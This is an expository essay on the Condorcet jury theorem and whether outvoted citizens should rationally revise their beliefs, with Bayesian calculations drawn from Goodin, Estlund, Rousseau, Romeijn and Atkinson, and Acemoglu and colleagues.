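Suppose she waits until one side leads by five votes and then believes that side. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler stops when he either reaches a target or goes broke (Sigman, 2009, *Gambler's Ruin Problem*). If each judge is right 60% of the time, the wrong side gets a five-vote lead first 11.6% of the time. Someone with an even prior who sees a margin of five should have a credence of 88.4% in the leading answer, so her doubt matches her rate of error.

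The same formula gives the chance that a concession will later be reversed. The person whose opinion is false gives it up when the margin against it first reaches 18, but there is a two in three chance that the margin will at some time fall back to 17, where she should narrowly favour her old opinion again. Once the margin reaches 28, the chance that it ever falls back to 17 is only 1.2%. So if more independent reports are available, she has good reason to keep listening after she first concludes that she was probably wrong.

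### Convincing majorities

An election normally has a fixed number of voters and one count, so the question is how large the electorate must be to make a convincing margin for the better policy likely. Hawthorne answered this for his 95% confident voter.

His tables include the margin of 18 votes that overturns odds of 999 to 1 when average competence is 0.6. An electorate of 139 has an 80% chance of producing at least that margin for the better policy, one of 206 has a 95% chance, and one of 281 has a 99% chance. Ninety voters, the average number needed to convince her in the sequential calculation, would produce it only a little more than half the time. A society therefore needs about three times that many voters to be reasonably sure of convincing her.

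According to Hawthorne, if average competence is only 0.51, a margin of 188 votes raises a voter's credence in the winning policy from 5% to 99%. An electorate of 29,310 has a 99% chance of giving the better policy at least that margin, because it needs only 50.3% of the vote and can expect about 51%. As the electorate grows further, the share needed to convince her falls towards one half while the expected share stays at 51%, so the better policy becomes almost as likely to win by a convincing margin as to win at all.

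Hawthorne offers this as support for Rousseau, who wrote in *The Social Contract* that when the opposing view wins, "it proves only that I was deceived." The theorem gives a high probability, not proof, that the voter was wrong, assuming the electorate is competent and its members vote their own judgment. Hawthorne says that even a very high posterior should leave some room for doubt, and that societies should reconsider their policies from time to time. The posterior rests only on the count and the evidence available before the ballot, so the policy's results are new evidence once it is in force. A voter who is 99% confident in the majority's policy after the count has odds of 99 to 1 in its favor. Results a hundred times more probable if the policy was the worse choice would return her to her original side.

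### Why there is always a minority

A competent group can divide even though enough votes can convince anyone, because the jurors vote before they know the tally. Independence requires each of them to report her own judgment, and a juror with competence 0.6 is mistaken four times in ten, without knowing beforehand which times those are. Twelve such jurors would be unanimous in only about one trial in 456. In every other trial, at least one juror learns from the count that she is in the minority or that the jury is tied.

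Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how common such division is. They had in mind people who put one question to several AI systems, but they use the standard jury model and note that it also covers jurors. As the panel grows, the share who give the minority answer tends to $1-p$, even though the majority becomes almost certain to be right. Among 100,000 judges with competence 0.51, about 49,000 will typically be on the losing side, so a dissenter faces a margin of about 2,000 even though a great many people agree with her.

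Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly split if there are at least two votes on each side. For $K$ judges, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-p)^{K-1}(Kp+1-p)-p^{K-1}\bigl(K(1-p)+p\bigr),$$

where the two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one judge is right and that at most one is wrong. Both vanish as $K$ grows, so a split becomes nearly certain unless the judges are infallible. Twenty judges who are each right 90% of the time have a majority that is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet they split visibly on about 61% of questions.

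When judges are less accurate, a large panel is more likely to be split than to have a correct majority. The chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly as $p^K$, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly as $\bigl(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\bigr)^K$. These rates are equal when $p$ is 0.8, and below that the chance of near-unanimity shrinks faster. If $p$ is 0.7 and a coin toss settles ties, the smallest panel for which a split is more likely than a correct majority has 14 judges. Its chance of a split is 95.3%, and its chance of a correct majority is 93.8%. In 89% of cases, the panel is split and its majority is right.

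Dissent is therefore no sign that the vote went wrong, but its size still matters. The 94% figure is an average over every count the 14 judges might produce. An 8 to 6 majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right, while a 10 to 4 majority has a 99.4% chance. Sasahara and colleagues point out that someone who trusts the panel less after a narrow vote may be responding correctly to the evidence, but they add that the majority "remains the best prediction."

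A judge in the minority is probably wrong, even though some judges were likely to end up there. On this panel of 14, the binomial distribution gives each judge a 26% chance of being in the minority. When she is, she is right less than one time in twenty. Even in an 8 to 6 vote, the best case for her, she has only a 15.5% chance of being right.

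## Goodin's paradox of persisting opposition

A juror outvoted 7 to 5 can sometimes rationally keep her answer, but a voter on the losing side of a national referendum rarely can, because even a tiny percentage margin may amount to thousands of votes. Goodin concluded in 2002 that even fairly small electoral majorities should be "rationally compelling" to voters who treat one another's ballots as evidence. He called this a jarring result for democratic theory. Parties that lose elections normally keep their beliefs, and most people think this is healthy.

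### The argument

The argument needs six premises. The first four are the assumptions of the standard jury model, applied to an electorate.

1. The question on the ballot has a correct answer.
2. Each voter is more likely than not to give that answer.
3. Voters judge independently, given the truth.
4. Votes for and against weigh the same.
5. The losing voter's own judgment counts as one vote among the others.
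6. Nobody starts out certain.

The first four premises yield the margin formula. The fifth stops the losing voter from giving her own side extra weight, and the sixth ensures that some finite margin would change her mind. A large electorate will almost always produce such a margin if she is wrong, so she should concede.

Suppose a million people vote and each has a 50.1% chance of being right. A typical result is 501,000 to 499,000. A single vote is very weak evidence, but a margin of 2,000 votes multiplies the odds on the winning answer by about 3,000. Someone who was 99.9% sure of the losing answer should now be 25% sure of it. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, the typical margin is 20,000 and the odds are multiplied by about 10³⁴⁷, which would overwhelm any ordinary degree of confidence.

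Competent voters will nearly always divide, but the paradox is that they stay divided once they know the count. This is a problem for anyone who defends majority rule on the ground that majorities are usually right, since the same reliability seems to make it irrational for the losers to keep disagreeing. Goodin (2003), in *Rationalizing Persisting Opposition*, a chapter of *Reflective Democracy*, looks for a way to "rationalize majoritarianism without derationalizing ongoing opposition". He therefore needs a defence of the losers that still leaves a reason to let the majority decide.

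### Rousseau's mistaken citizen

Rousseau had reached a similar conclusion in 1762, in the chapter "Voting" of *The Social Contract*. He asks how citizens who vote against a law can be free and yet subject to it. He answers that the assembly asks them whether the law conforms to the general will, which is what they all want as citizens, and not whether they approve of the law. Each vote is an opinion on that question, and the count settles it. In the line that Hawthorne cites, Rousseau concludes that if the other side wins, the count proves that the citizen was mistaken. He adds that if the citizen's own opinion had prevailed, he would have achieved the opposite of what he really willed, and it is in that case that he would not have been free.

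He adds the proviso that the qualities of the general will must still reside in the majority, which plays roughly the same role as the premise that voters are competent. According to Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, the proviso leaves the losing citizen with two options. She can conclude either that the others did not address the question put to them, in which case the decision is not legitimate, or that she was wrong.

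Under the jury theorem, a majority vote is evidence that the minority is mistaken, but not proof. Rousseau's claim that it is proof also fits badly with his own advice that the graver the question, the closer the winning opinion should come to unanimity, and that a majority of one is enough when a decision is urgent. If any majority proved the minority mistaken, there would be no reason to ask for a bigger one. The advice makes more sense if a bigger majority is better evidence, although by the margin formula Rousseau should have asked for a larger lead in votes, not a larger share of them.

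### Wollheim's paradox

In 1962 the philosopher Richard Wollheim published a different puzzle about the losing voter. González-Ricoy lays it out in four steps in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*. A citizen believes that the state ought to enact policy A. As a democrat, she also believes that it ought to enact whatever the majority chooses. The majority chooses B, which is incompatible with A. She therefore seems to believe both that the state ought to enact A and that it ought to enact B.

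*A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (1993) quotes Wollheim's stipulation that the voter chooses A "because he thinks that A is the best policy". The citizen's choice therefore expresses a belief about the policies, not just a taste, and the result of the vote appears to give her a second belief that contradicts it.

According to Berndt Rasmussen's *Democracy and the Common Good* (2013), Wollheim's own solution is that the two beliefs rest on different principles, one about the democratic procedure and one about the policies themselves. González-Ricoy defends a version of this and quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron in support. A citizen can believe both "A is the right decision" and "The state should implement B" without contradiction, because the first is her contribution to a disagreement and the second is her answer to what to do given that people disagree.

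That solution doesn't help with Goodin's puzzle, which concerns the single proposition that A is the better policy. If the vote count lowers the citizen's credence in that proposition to 25%, she can't also think it more likely than not, even if she distinguishes it from other questions.

González-Ricoy points out that Wollheim's paradox does not depend on majority rule. It would also arise for someone who thought that the state ought to enact whatever the Pope, the experts, or a lottery chose. The lottery raises Wollheim's paradox without Goodin's. If a citizen who thinks A is better has committed to accepting the result of a draw, and the draw selects B, she still faces Wollheim's paradox, but she has no reason to doubt that A is better, because the draw is no evidence about policy. If the experts choose B, she faces both paradoxes. If Goodin's argument succeeds, it removes Wollheim's paradox,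 because the losing citizen stops believing that the state ought to enact A.

González-Ricoy objects to that last possibility. His example is Mary, who doesn't trust her own taste in restaurants and votes for whatever dish she expects her friends to choose. If all her friends did the same, there would be no majority for anyone to follow. The objection is a good one against people who look to the majority before they vote, but Goodin's voter votes on her own judgment and changes her mind only after the count, so the majority she defers to consists of real judgments.

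González-Ricoy also observes that many citizens vote for A knowing they will lose, keep believing in A, and are not irrational to do so. The first two points are true of real voters, but the third is what Goodin's argument puts in doubt.

### Escapes that cost too much

*Democracy and Liberty*, a review of Goodin's book and three others by the political theorist George Klosko (2005), describes Bayes' rule as adding a "feedback loop" to Condorcet's theorem. Goodin finds that none of four ways of breaking the loop produces the result he wants, and his own test suggests why.

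The most drastic response is to give up Bayesian reasoning. But Condorcet's theorem doesn't use Bayes' rule, so a losing voter who accepts the theorem would still have to explain why she disbelieves a majority she regards as almost infallible. Another response is to treat disagreement as a sign that people are unreliable, but that discredits the majority along with the minority, and with it the epistemic case for majority rule. Supposing that smaller groups are inherently more reliable damages that case even more, because it would be a reason to let the minority decide. The last response is that each election is different. That may be true, but the argument applies even to a single election, because the votes in it are evidence about the question on that ballot.

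Goodin then turns to arguments from politics. He had already allowed in 2002 that features of politics outside the Bayesian model can make persistent opposition rational. One argument is that democracy needs an opposition. This is a reason for someone to keep putting the minority's case, but a belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is true. Another argument is proceduralism, the view that a majority's decision binds because the procedure was fair. It explains why the losers obey, but not why they should still think they were right.

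Some of the arguments weaken the votes as evidence. If ballots only record wishes and have no propositional content, the loser learns nothing from them. If people vote strategically, their ballots may not show what they believe. Biased perception and segmented pools of information, where different groups hear different things, cast doubt on the premises about competence and independence. These can be sound reasons to resist a particular majority, but they tend to justify opposition by giving reason to trust that majority less.

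The remaining possibility is that voters have different interests. If each voter is answering "which policy is better for me?", they are not all answering the same question, and a majority for B shows only that B suits most of them. Goodin's solution starts from a similar idea.

### Facts and values

Goodin argues that a vote mixes facts and values, and that only the facts should affect other people's beliefs. Majority rule is rational because majorities have epistemic power over shared matters of fact, but they have no such authority over evaluations, so it is rational for the minority to keep opposing them.

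A Swedish referendum shows how the mixture works. In 2006 the City of Stockholm voted on whether to make a trial congestion tax permanent, and about 53% voted yes. Many people in the surrounding municipalities drove into the city and thought they should have a say, so 14 municipalities held their own votes. About 60% of those votes were against the tax, which made the combined total 52.5% against. Berndt Rasmussen uses the case to show how much a majority can depend on who gets to vote. The case also poses a problem for treating ballots as evidence. If each ballot were an independent report on whether the tax was the better policy for the whole area, a city resident who voted no should have conceded after the first count and changed her mind back after the second. It is more natural to suppose that residents and commuters mostly differed about who should pay for clear streets, and that neither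 group's votes gave the other much reason to think it was mistaken.

Goodin's answer can remove nearly all the pressure to concede. Suppose that 100,000 people vote on a similar tax. Of these, 20,000 vote only on whether it would cut traffic by a fifth, and each has a 55% chance of judging that correctly. The other 80,000 vote on fairness, cost or convenience, and the losing voter expects them to split about evenly, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The tax wins by 3,000 votes.

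The 20,000 should favour the correct answer by about 2,000 votes, but the margin among the other 80,000 could easily be 8,000 either way. The result therefore multiplies the odds that the tax reduces traffic by only about 1.2. Had all 100,000 voted on the traffic question alone, the same margin would have multiplied the odds by more than 10²⁶⁰. In the mixed vote, even a 55 to 45 percent result would not quite double the odds.

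The protection disappears if voters answer the factual question separately. Suppose the 20,000 voted 11,000 to 9,000 that the tax would cut traffic. A voter who thought it would not should then abandon that belief. If she opposed the tax because of that belief, she has lost her reason for opposing it. But if she opposed it because she thought it unfair to commuters, she can accept the majority's view of the traffic and vote no again.

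So the solution helps people who disagree with the majority about values, but not those who share its values and disagree only about how to achieve them. When a party's members agree on their aims and vote on tactics, the losers are in the same position as the juror.

Klosko doubts that voters can separate the two parts. Goodin's longest example is a group trying to identify a distant bird, which he compares to choosing the best candidate. Klosko replies that people who disagree about candidates usually stress different qualities of a good leader. For example, one candidate is cleverer and the other more decisive. The majority may well be right about both facts, but that doesn't make it reliable on which candidate is better, because nobody knows which considerations the voters had in mind.

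This strengthens the case for persistent opposition, since a loser who can't tell which facts the majority believed has little to concede. But it weakens the other half of Goodin's solution, because a ballot that can't inform the losers about the facts can't show anyone else that the majority got them right. The ballot also decides the whole policy, including the part on which Goodin thinks majorities have no authority, so majority rule needs another justification for that part, such as fairness. The majority can't always be trusted on questions that do have an answer, either. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora 2024) models elections in which one option is correct for everybody in some circumstances, while voters' interests conflict in others. Under some conditions, the majority's chance of choosing correctly does not approach 1 as the electorate grows.

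### If moral questions have answers

Goodin's solution assumes that majorities lack authority over values, but the jury theorem alone gives no reason to think so. The theorem requires only that the question have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Estlund supposes that a progressive income tax might be more just than a flat rate by some objective standard. If so, and if voters are independent and better than chance at telling which is more just, a large majority for the progressive tax is as strong evidence about justice as a similar majority would be on a factual question about traffic. Hawthorne applies his theorem directly to the choice of the better policy, without separating facts from values.

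Someone could try to keep Goodin's exemption by denying that moral questions have correct answers. But if there is no truth about whether the tax is fair, the losing voter can't claim to be right, even though the majority can't show that she is wrong.

Horn (2025), in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy*, defends a strong version of this position. He argues that no policy is correct independently of what voters want, and that elections exist to satisfy their wishes. On this view, a losing voter has no reason to doubt her preference. But if she also believed that the group ought to adopt her policy, she has to give up that belief without any calculation, because what the group ought to do follows from how its members chose. This is a more complete concession than Bayes' rule would require.

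Horn's view also depends on ballots being a good record of what people want. But *Unveiling the vote* argues that large elections are unlikely to record this reliably if voters are largely rational and self-interested.

Horn reports that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin takes a less sweeping position. Whether a town should build a sports centre or a road depends on what its residents prefer, so counting their preferences is a fairly safe way to find the right answer. Whether capital punishment is right does not depend on how many people favour it. Dworkin therefore thinks that some moral questions have right answers that voters can get wrong. On those questions, a losing voter cannot appeal to the difference between facts and values. She has to argue that voters are no better than chance at moral judgment, or that they all absorbed the same prejudice, and she needs evidence for either claim.

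### Obeying without agreeing

Estlund agrees that political questions can have correct answers, but he rejects the demand that the minority accept the majority's. He objects to what he calls correctness theories, such as Rousseau's, on which a law is legitimate only if it is correct. A losing voter who accepts such a theory and finds no fault in the procedure has to obey the law and also believe that it is right. Even if the law still seems wrong to her, she must judge it right because the vote is a reliable guide. Estlund thinks reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgment in this way on important matters. He quotes John Rawls, who wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that citizens normally submit their conduct to democratic authority but not their judgment.

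The claim that the state has no business demanding that she change her mind is persuasive, but it does not change the arithmetic. Whether she has good reason to change her mind is a separate question. Estlund argues that she does not, because she can trust the majority only if she thinks voters are better than chance, and she has no firmer basis for thinking so than for her own moral judgment. Her disagreement with the result is therefore a good reason to doubt the procedure.

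A voter's disagreement with the majority gives her a reason to doubt the voters' competence, but often a weak one. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that voters are better than chance on such questions. She thinks a large majority is almost certainly right if they are, and almost certainly wrong if they aren't. If she is right 60% of the time herself, learning that a large majority disagrees with her should lower her confidence in the voters from 90% to 86%. To reject the verdict on these grounds, she must already have had serious doubts about the voters or be right much more than 60% of the time.

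Under epistemic proceduralism, Estlund's alternative to correctness theories, a law is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that tends to be correct, even when the law itself is mistaken. The procedure must be better than random, and the best of those that can be defended in terms all reasonable citizens can accept. A losing voter can then say that the vote was properly conducted and that she ought to obey the law, while still saying that the law is wrong.

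González-Ricoy adds reasons for obeying that don't depend on the majority's reliability. A citizen may be certain which tax reform is just and able to impose it, and still hold back because she doesn't want to force her will on people for their own good. He also thinks a democratic people has a limited right to make its own mistakes. He suggests that some demonstrators against the 2013 Egyptian coup may have combined dissent and support in this way, by defending President Morsi's election while opposing his policies.

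The jury theorem is a problem for epistemic proceduralism because it seems to make a modestly reliable procedure nearly infallible in a large electorate, so a voter in the minority would again have to think she was probably wrong. Estlund replies that competence can vary from one question to another. Suppose voters are right 55% of the time on 60 questions out of 100 and 45% of the time on the other 40. In a large electorate, the majority will be right on nearly all of the 60 and wrong on nearly all of the 40. Both kinds of question produce splits of about 55 to 45, so a voter can't tell from the count which kind she is facing. The majority's verdict then multiplies the odds on its answer by only 1.5, however many people voted, and a voter who was 75% sure that the law was unjust can still be 67% sure.

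A voter who began at 60% would end at exactly 50%, with no view either way. *The Suspension Problem for Epistemic Democracy* (2023) treats this kind of outcome as a more serious threat than deference. It argues that if democratic decisions tend to be correct, the minority may have to suspend its political beliefs even when it need not adopt the majority's, and that this conflicts with the principle of self-government. Estlund's voter can still obey a law without agreeing with it, but if the procedure is reliable enough to justify her obedience, she may no longer have a firm opinion against the law.

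## Doubt about the majority's competence

Estlund's voter kept some of her confidence because she was not sure that voters were better than chance on the question. The margin formula excludes that doubt by treating the judges' competence as known. If an outvoted member does not know how competent the judges are, the count is evidence about their competence as well as about the question, and she has to update her beliefs about both together.

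### One vote, two possible competences

Goodin and Estlund reverse Condorcet's reasoning and infer the voters' competence from the result of a vote. In a large electorate of independent voters, the correct answer's share of the vote is very close to the voters' competence. So if an answer wins by 60% to 40%, either it is correct and competence is about 0.6, or it is wrong and competence is about 0.4. The count fits both explanations equally well. The inference needs a large electorate. With 10,000 voters, the share usually falls within a percentage point of the competence, but a jury of twelve that splits 7 to 5 could easily have a competence of 0.45 or 0.75.

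To choose between the two figures, they consider a principle of charity, under which people should presume their fellow citizens are more likely to be right than wrong unless they have a special reason for doubt. The principle is a stronger reason to side with the majority when the vote is lopsided. After a 70 to 30 vote, someone who rejects the result has to believe the average voter gets such questions wrong seven times in ten, which a charitable person will find hard to accept. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, the rival figures are 0.501 and 0.499, and even a charitable person has little reason to prefer the first.

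We can put numbers on this. Let $f(v)$ measure how plausible she found a competence of $v$ before the vote, and suppose that her opinion of the voters didn't depend on which answer is correct. If a large electorate gives the winning answer a share $v$, the vote multiplies the odds on that answer by

$$\frac{f(v)}{f(1-v)}.$$

If her opinion of the voters' competence follows a bell curve centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she is 84% sure that they are better than chance.

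| Winning share in a large electorate | Factor on the odds | Credence in the winning answer, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 55% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 60% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 70% | 55 | 86% |

The number of voters does not appear in the table because, once the electorate is large enough for the vote share to be a precise guide to competence, further votes in the same proportion add nothing. Under the margin formula, a 51 to 49 result among a hundred million voters would be decisive, but this voter should barely change their belief. Goodin and Estlund regard that as an improvement, because they find it embarrassing that the standard theorem makes a narrow win in a large electorate almost as conclusive as a landslide.

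The charitable view that voters are competent is only a presumption, and sometimes a larger majority gives more reason to doubt it. For example, if 90% of voters take one side of a racially charged issue in an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black, nobody should conclude that voters are 90% accurate on such questions without first ruling out that people voted by race.

### Competence above one half but otherwise unknown

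Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, study a milder doubt. Their observer is sure that jurors are better than chance but does not know by how much, so she treats every competence from 0.5 to 1 as equally plausible. She also initially considers guilt and innocence equally likely.

The calculation becomes simple if we work with $r$, the chance that a juror votes "guilty". If the defendant is guilty, $r$ is the jurors' competence and lies above one half. If he is innocent, $r$ is 1 minus their competence and lies below one half. The observer's prior therefore spreads evenly over all values of $r$ from 0 to 1, and asking whether the defendant is guilty amounts to asking whether $r$ is above one half. After $h$ votes for guilt and $k$ for innocence, in a jury of $n$,

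$$P(\text{not }G\mid\text{tally})=\frac{(n+1)!}{h!\,k!}\int_0^{1/2} r^h(1-r)^k\,dr.$$

This is also the chance of getting at least $h+1$ heads in $n+1$ tosses of a fair coin. For a unanimous jury of ten, that means eleven heads in eleven tosses. The chance of that is 1 in 2,048, so the probability of guilt is 99.95%. For a jury of 100 that votes 56 to 44 for guilt, it means at least 57 heads in 101 tosses. The chance of that is 11.6%, so the probability of guilt is 88.4%.

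The margin formula ranks these verdicts the other way round, because the 10 to 0 vote has a margin of 10 and the 56 to 44 vote a margin of 12. If jurors are known to be right 60% of the time, the formula gives the verdicts a 98.3% and a 99.2% chance of being correct. Romeijn and Atkinson's observer trusts the small jury more because its unanimity suggests that the jurors found the case easy, while the nearly even split in the large jury suggests that they found it hard. A vote of 10 to 0 is within two standard deviations of the expected result only if competence is at least 0.71, and a vote of 56 to 44 only if it is at most 0.66. (Romeijn and Atkinson print 0.79 and 0.61, but the solutions to their equation are 0.71 and 0.66.) So if the two juries are equally competent, at least one of the votes is more than two standard deviations from the expected result.

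Romeijn and Atkinson argue that the observer uses the vote once, to update her beliefs about $r$, and that her conclusions about the jurors' competence and the defendant's guilt both follow from those beliefs. This is their reply to the worry that she uses the vote twice, once to estimate competence and again to judge the defendant.

They also prove what happens as the jury grows:

- If the margin stays fixed, the probability that the majority is right falls towards one half. A margin of 12 gives 88% in a jury of 100, 65% in a jury of 1,000 and 55% in a jury of 10,000.
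- If the majority's share stays fixed at any figure above one half, the probability that it is right tends to 1.
- The probability also tends to 1 if the margin grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, even if the majority's share shrinks towards one half.

The square root appears because $\sqrt{n}$ is the standard deviation of the margin when $n$ people vote by tossing coins. For large juries, a margin of $\sqrt{n}$ makes the majority about 84% likely to be right, and a margin of $2\sqrt{n}$ about 98%.

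This kind of doubt can justify an outvoted member in keeping her view, but only when the vote is close. When a million voters split 501,000 to 499,000, the margin is $2\sqrt{n}$, and the vote multiplies the odds on the winning answer by 43, compared with about 3,000 when competence was known to be 50.1%. With the factor of 43, a member who was 99.9% sure of the losing answer before the vote would still be 96% sure of it. But if the million split 51% to 49%, the margin is $20\sqrt{n}$, and she should defer to the majority.

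### A dissent that more votes cannot overturn

She gains much more protection if she allows that the voters might be worse than chance. Suppose she is 90% sure of her answer, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the voters' competence on this question is 0.6 and a 20% chance that it is 0.4. Before the vote, she has four possibilities to consider, because she may be right or wrong and the voters' competence may be 0.6 or 0.4.

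| Her answer | Voters' competence | Probability before the vote | Share she should expect to vote against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.6 | 0.72 | 40% |
| right | 0.4 | 0.18 | 60% |
| wrong | 0.6 | 0.08 | 60% |
| wrong | 0.4 | 0.02 | 40% |

A large electorate then votes 60 to 40 against her. That rules out the first and last possibilities and leaves the middle two, which had probabilities of 0.18 and 0.08. The majority is right only in the second of these, so the probability that it is right is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, and she is still 69% sure of her own answer.

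More votes in the same proportion cannot raise the probability of the majority's answer above that figure. Under either remaining explanation, each vote has a 60% chance of going against her and a 40% chance of supporting her. Any tally is therefore as likely under one as under the other, so it cannot favour either. The votes can only rule out the other two possibilities, and the first hundred do so almost completely.

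| Votes against and for her answer | Majority's answer, if competence may be 0.6 or 0.4 | Majority's answer, if competence is known to be 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 15% | 20% |
| 30 to 20 | 29% | 87% |
| 60 to 40 | 31% | 99.7% |
| 600 to 400 | 31% | over 99.99% |

In general, if she has a credence $c$ that the voters are competent, and the only alternative is that they are equally far below chance, a large majority multiplies the odds on its answer by $c/(1-c)$. In this example the factor is 4. So she can rationally keep her own answer, however large the electorate, if before the vote she was more confident in it than in the voters' competence. A voter who is 99.9% sure of her answer can do so if she gives a probability of just over one in a thousand to the voters being worse than chance.

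Goodin's argument relies heavily on the premise that voters are better than chance. For it to make every losing voter concede, each has to be more confident of that premise than of her own answer. Goodin and Estlund think it is hard to settle directly whether the premise is true. It is hard to see how people who know nothing could do systematically worse than guessing, and poorly informed voters may have shortcuts that lead them to sensible choices. But if voters all rely on the same misleading sources, most of them could be wrong.

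### Why shared evidence may not bring agreement

The 0.31 example conflicts with a result in Bayesian theory that Leonard Savage stated in 1954. Two people who start with different opinions, and who both give the truth some chance, should end up agreeing if they see enough of the same informative evidence. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this result depends heavily on knowing how to interpret the evidence. In its model, two people watch the same endless series of signals, each pointing to one of two answers, but are unsure how often the signals point to the right one. The signals could be votes. Both learn the long-run proportion of signals for each answer. But if that proportion could arise whichever answer is true, it doesn't reveal the answer, and their initial disagreement can last forever.

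An earlier version, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), gives almost the same case as the 0.31 example, with signals that are right either 30% or 70% of the time. It also proves that two people will eventually agree if both are certain that the signals are right more than half the time, even if they don't know how much more. Romeijn and Atkinson's observer is certain of this, so a steady majority always convinces her in the end.

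The 2016 paper proves that even a tiny doubt can keep two people from agreeing. In a version of its example that uses votes, two voters each think there is a 10% chance that answer B is right. The first is 99% sure that the electorate's competence is within half a percentage point of 60%, and the second is 99% sure that it is within half a point of 65%. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that she has misjudged the electorate completely, in which case she considers every competence from 0% to 100% equally plausible.

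If 100 people vote 60 to 40 for B, both voters become at least 98% sure of B. If 10,000 people vote 6,000 to 4,000 for B, the first becomes 99.9% sure, but the second returns to 10%. A 60 to 40 split is quite plausible among 100 voters with a competence of 65% but almost impossible among 10,000, so the second voter concludes that she has misjudged the electorate. Her fallback opinion treats competences of 0.6 and 0.4 as equally plausible, so she learns nothing about B from the vote. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that two people's beliefs can come close together for a long time before moving apart again.

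The second voter's return to 10% depends on what she believes about the electorate when the result astonishes her. If the two voters' opinions about competence had instead followed narrow normal distributions, centred on 60% and 65% with a standard deviation of two points, a large 60 to 40 vote would have multiplied each voter's odds on B by more than 10²¹. The second voter would have been just as surprised by the result, but she would have found a competence of 60% far less surprising than one of 40%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that agreement tends to survive small doubts when the probability of extreme values falls off as fast as in a normal distribution, but not when it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution.

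They argue that people should sometimes doubt their evidence in this way. If inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, they have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but if they find it in every building, they should suspect their instruments.

### "They disagree with me, so they are unreliable"

Estlund treats an outvoted member's disagreement with the result as a reason to doubt the voters. In the 0.31 example, Bayes' rule does require her credence that they are competent to fall, from 80% to 31%. When a large majority votes against her, she must divide her odds that the voters are competent by her odds that her own answer is right. Her odds on her answer were 9:1, so her odds on their competence fall from 4:1 to 4:9. One voter's disagreement would lower her credence in their competence only from 80% to 74%.

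But the same vote must lower her confidence in her answer, from 90% to 69%. If she thought beforehand that the voters were more likely than not to be competent, then in this model no majority against her can make her surer that she is right. If she lowers her opinion of the voters when they disagree with her, Bayes' rule also requires her to raise it when they agree. A large majority for her answer would have multiplied the odds that they are competent by 9, raising her credence in their competence from 80% to 97%. If she had been certain that they were competent, their disagreement could not have lowered her opinion of them.

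The outvoted member can also easily count the disagreement twice. Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, describe a mistake they call pre-screening, in which people use an expert's statements to judge his credibility and then use that revised judgment to weigh the same statements. Suppose the outvoted member lowers her credence in the voters' competence to 31% and then uses that figure to weigh the vote. She would give the majority's answer a probability of about 5% and become 95% sure of her own, so a vote that should have lowered her confidence would raise it. Hsiaw and Cheng argue that this mistake can produce lasting disagreement even between people who start with the same beliefs and see the same information.

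Her judgment of the voters' competence can also be no better than the reasoning she uses to test them. Philosophers dispute whether she may use her reasoning on the disputed question to judge them, but this limit remains even if she compares her answers with theirs over many questions. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who judge sources by how often the sources agree with their own reasoning, which they wrongly assume to be unbiased. When that reasoning is weak, small biases can produce large differences in which sources they trust.

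Suppose someone follows her party's line on one question in ten and reasons for herself on the rest, where she is right 55% of the time. The party line is right half the time. A newspaper that is always right would agree with her on 54.5% of questions, and one that always prints the party line would agree with her on 55%. If she judges newspapers by how often they agree with her, she will rate the useless one slightly above the perfect one. She knows she is a weak judge and would expect about 55% agreement from a newspaper that is always right, so that figure won't seem low to her.

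### What a track record can do

She can avoid these problems if she has evidence about the voters that doesn't depend on her own opinions. Suppose a typical voter got 80 right out of 100 comparable questions whose answers are now known. If voters' competence on all such questions is either 0.6 or 0.4, this record multiplies the odds on 0.6 by $1.5^{60}$, or about 37 billion. The majority's disagreement still divides those odds by 9, but this is too small a change to matter, so the outvoted member should be almost certain that she was wrong.

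She should concede even on a much weaker record, with only three more right answers than wrong. With two more, the odds on the voters' competence would rise from 4:1 to 9:1, matching her odds on her own answer and leaving her at 50%. She also doesn't need to assume that competence is either 0.6 or 0.4. If she began by treating every competence from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, a record of 80 right answers out of 100 would leave about one chance in three billion that the voters' competence is below one half.

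These calculations assume that competence is the same on every comparable question. Estlund supposed that it varies, and Goodin and Estlund infer that it does because margins differ between elections, at least if people vote on what they believe to be true. If competence varies, a record of 80 out of 100 may come from 80 questions that nearly everyone gets right and 20 that nearly everyone gets wrong, and a large majority would be wrong on one question in five.

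If competence varies in this way, the outvoted member needs to know the majority's record rather than individual voters' records. Suppose that large majorities were right on 80 of 100 comparable questions. Before she takes her own view into account, she should think this majority is about 80% likely to be right, as in the 0.31 example. She is now relying on a measurement instead of a guess about the voters, but she can still reasonably dissent. She would have to concede if majorities had been right more than nine times in ten. With a record of 99 out of 100, she should be about 92% sure that the majority is right, even after counting her own view.

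Either kind of record requires someone to know the correct answers. Past tallies cannot identify them, because the tallies would be equally probable if every answer were reversed and every competence $p$ replaced by $1-p$. Estlund made a similar objection in 1993, in a passage that Hawthorne quotes. He doubted that anyone could establish voters' competence without "independent public knowledge of the answer key", which is what the vote was supposed to reveal. Experts disagree about whether past policies were the best available, and nobody sees how the rejected policies would have turned out.

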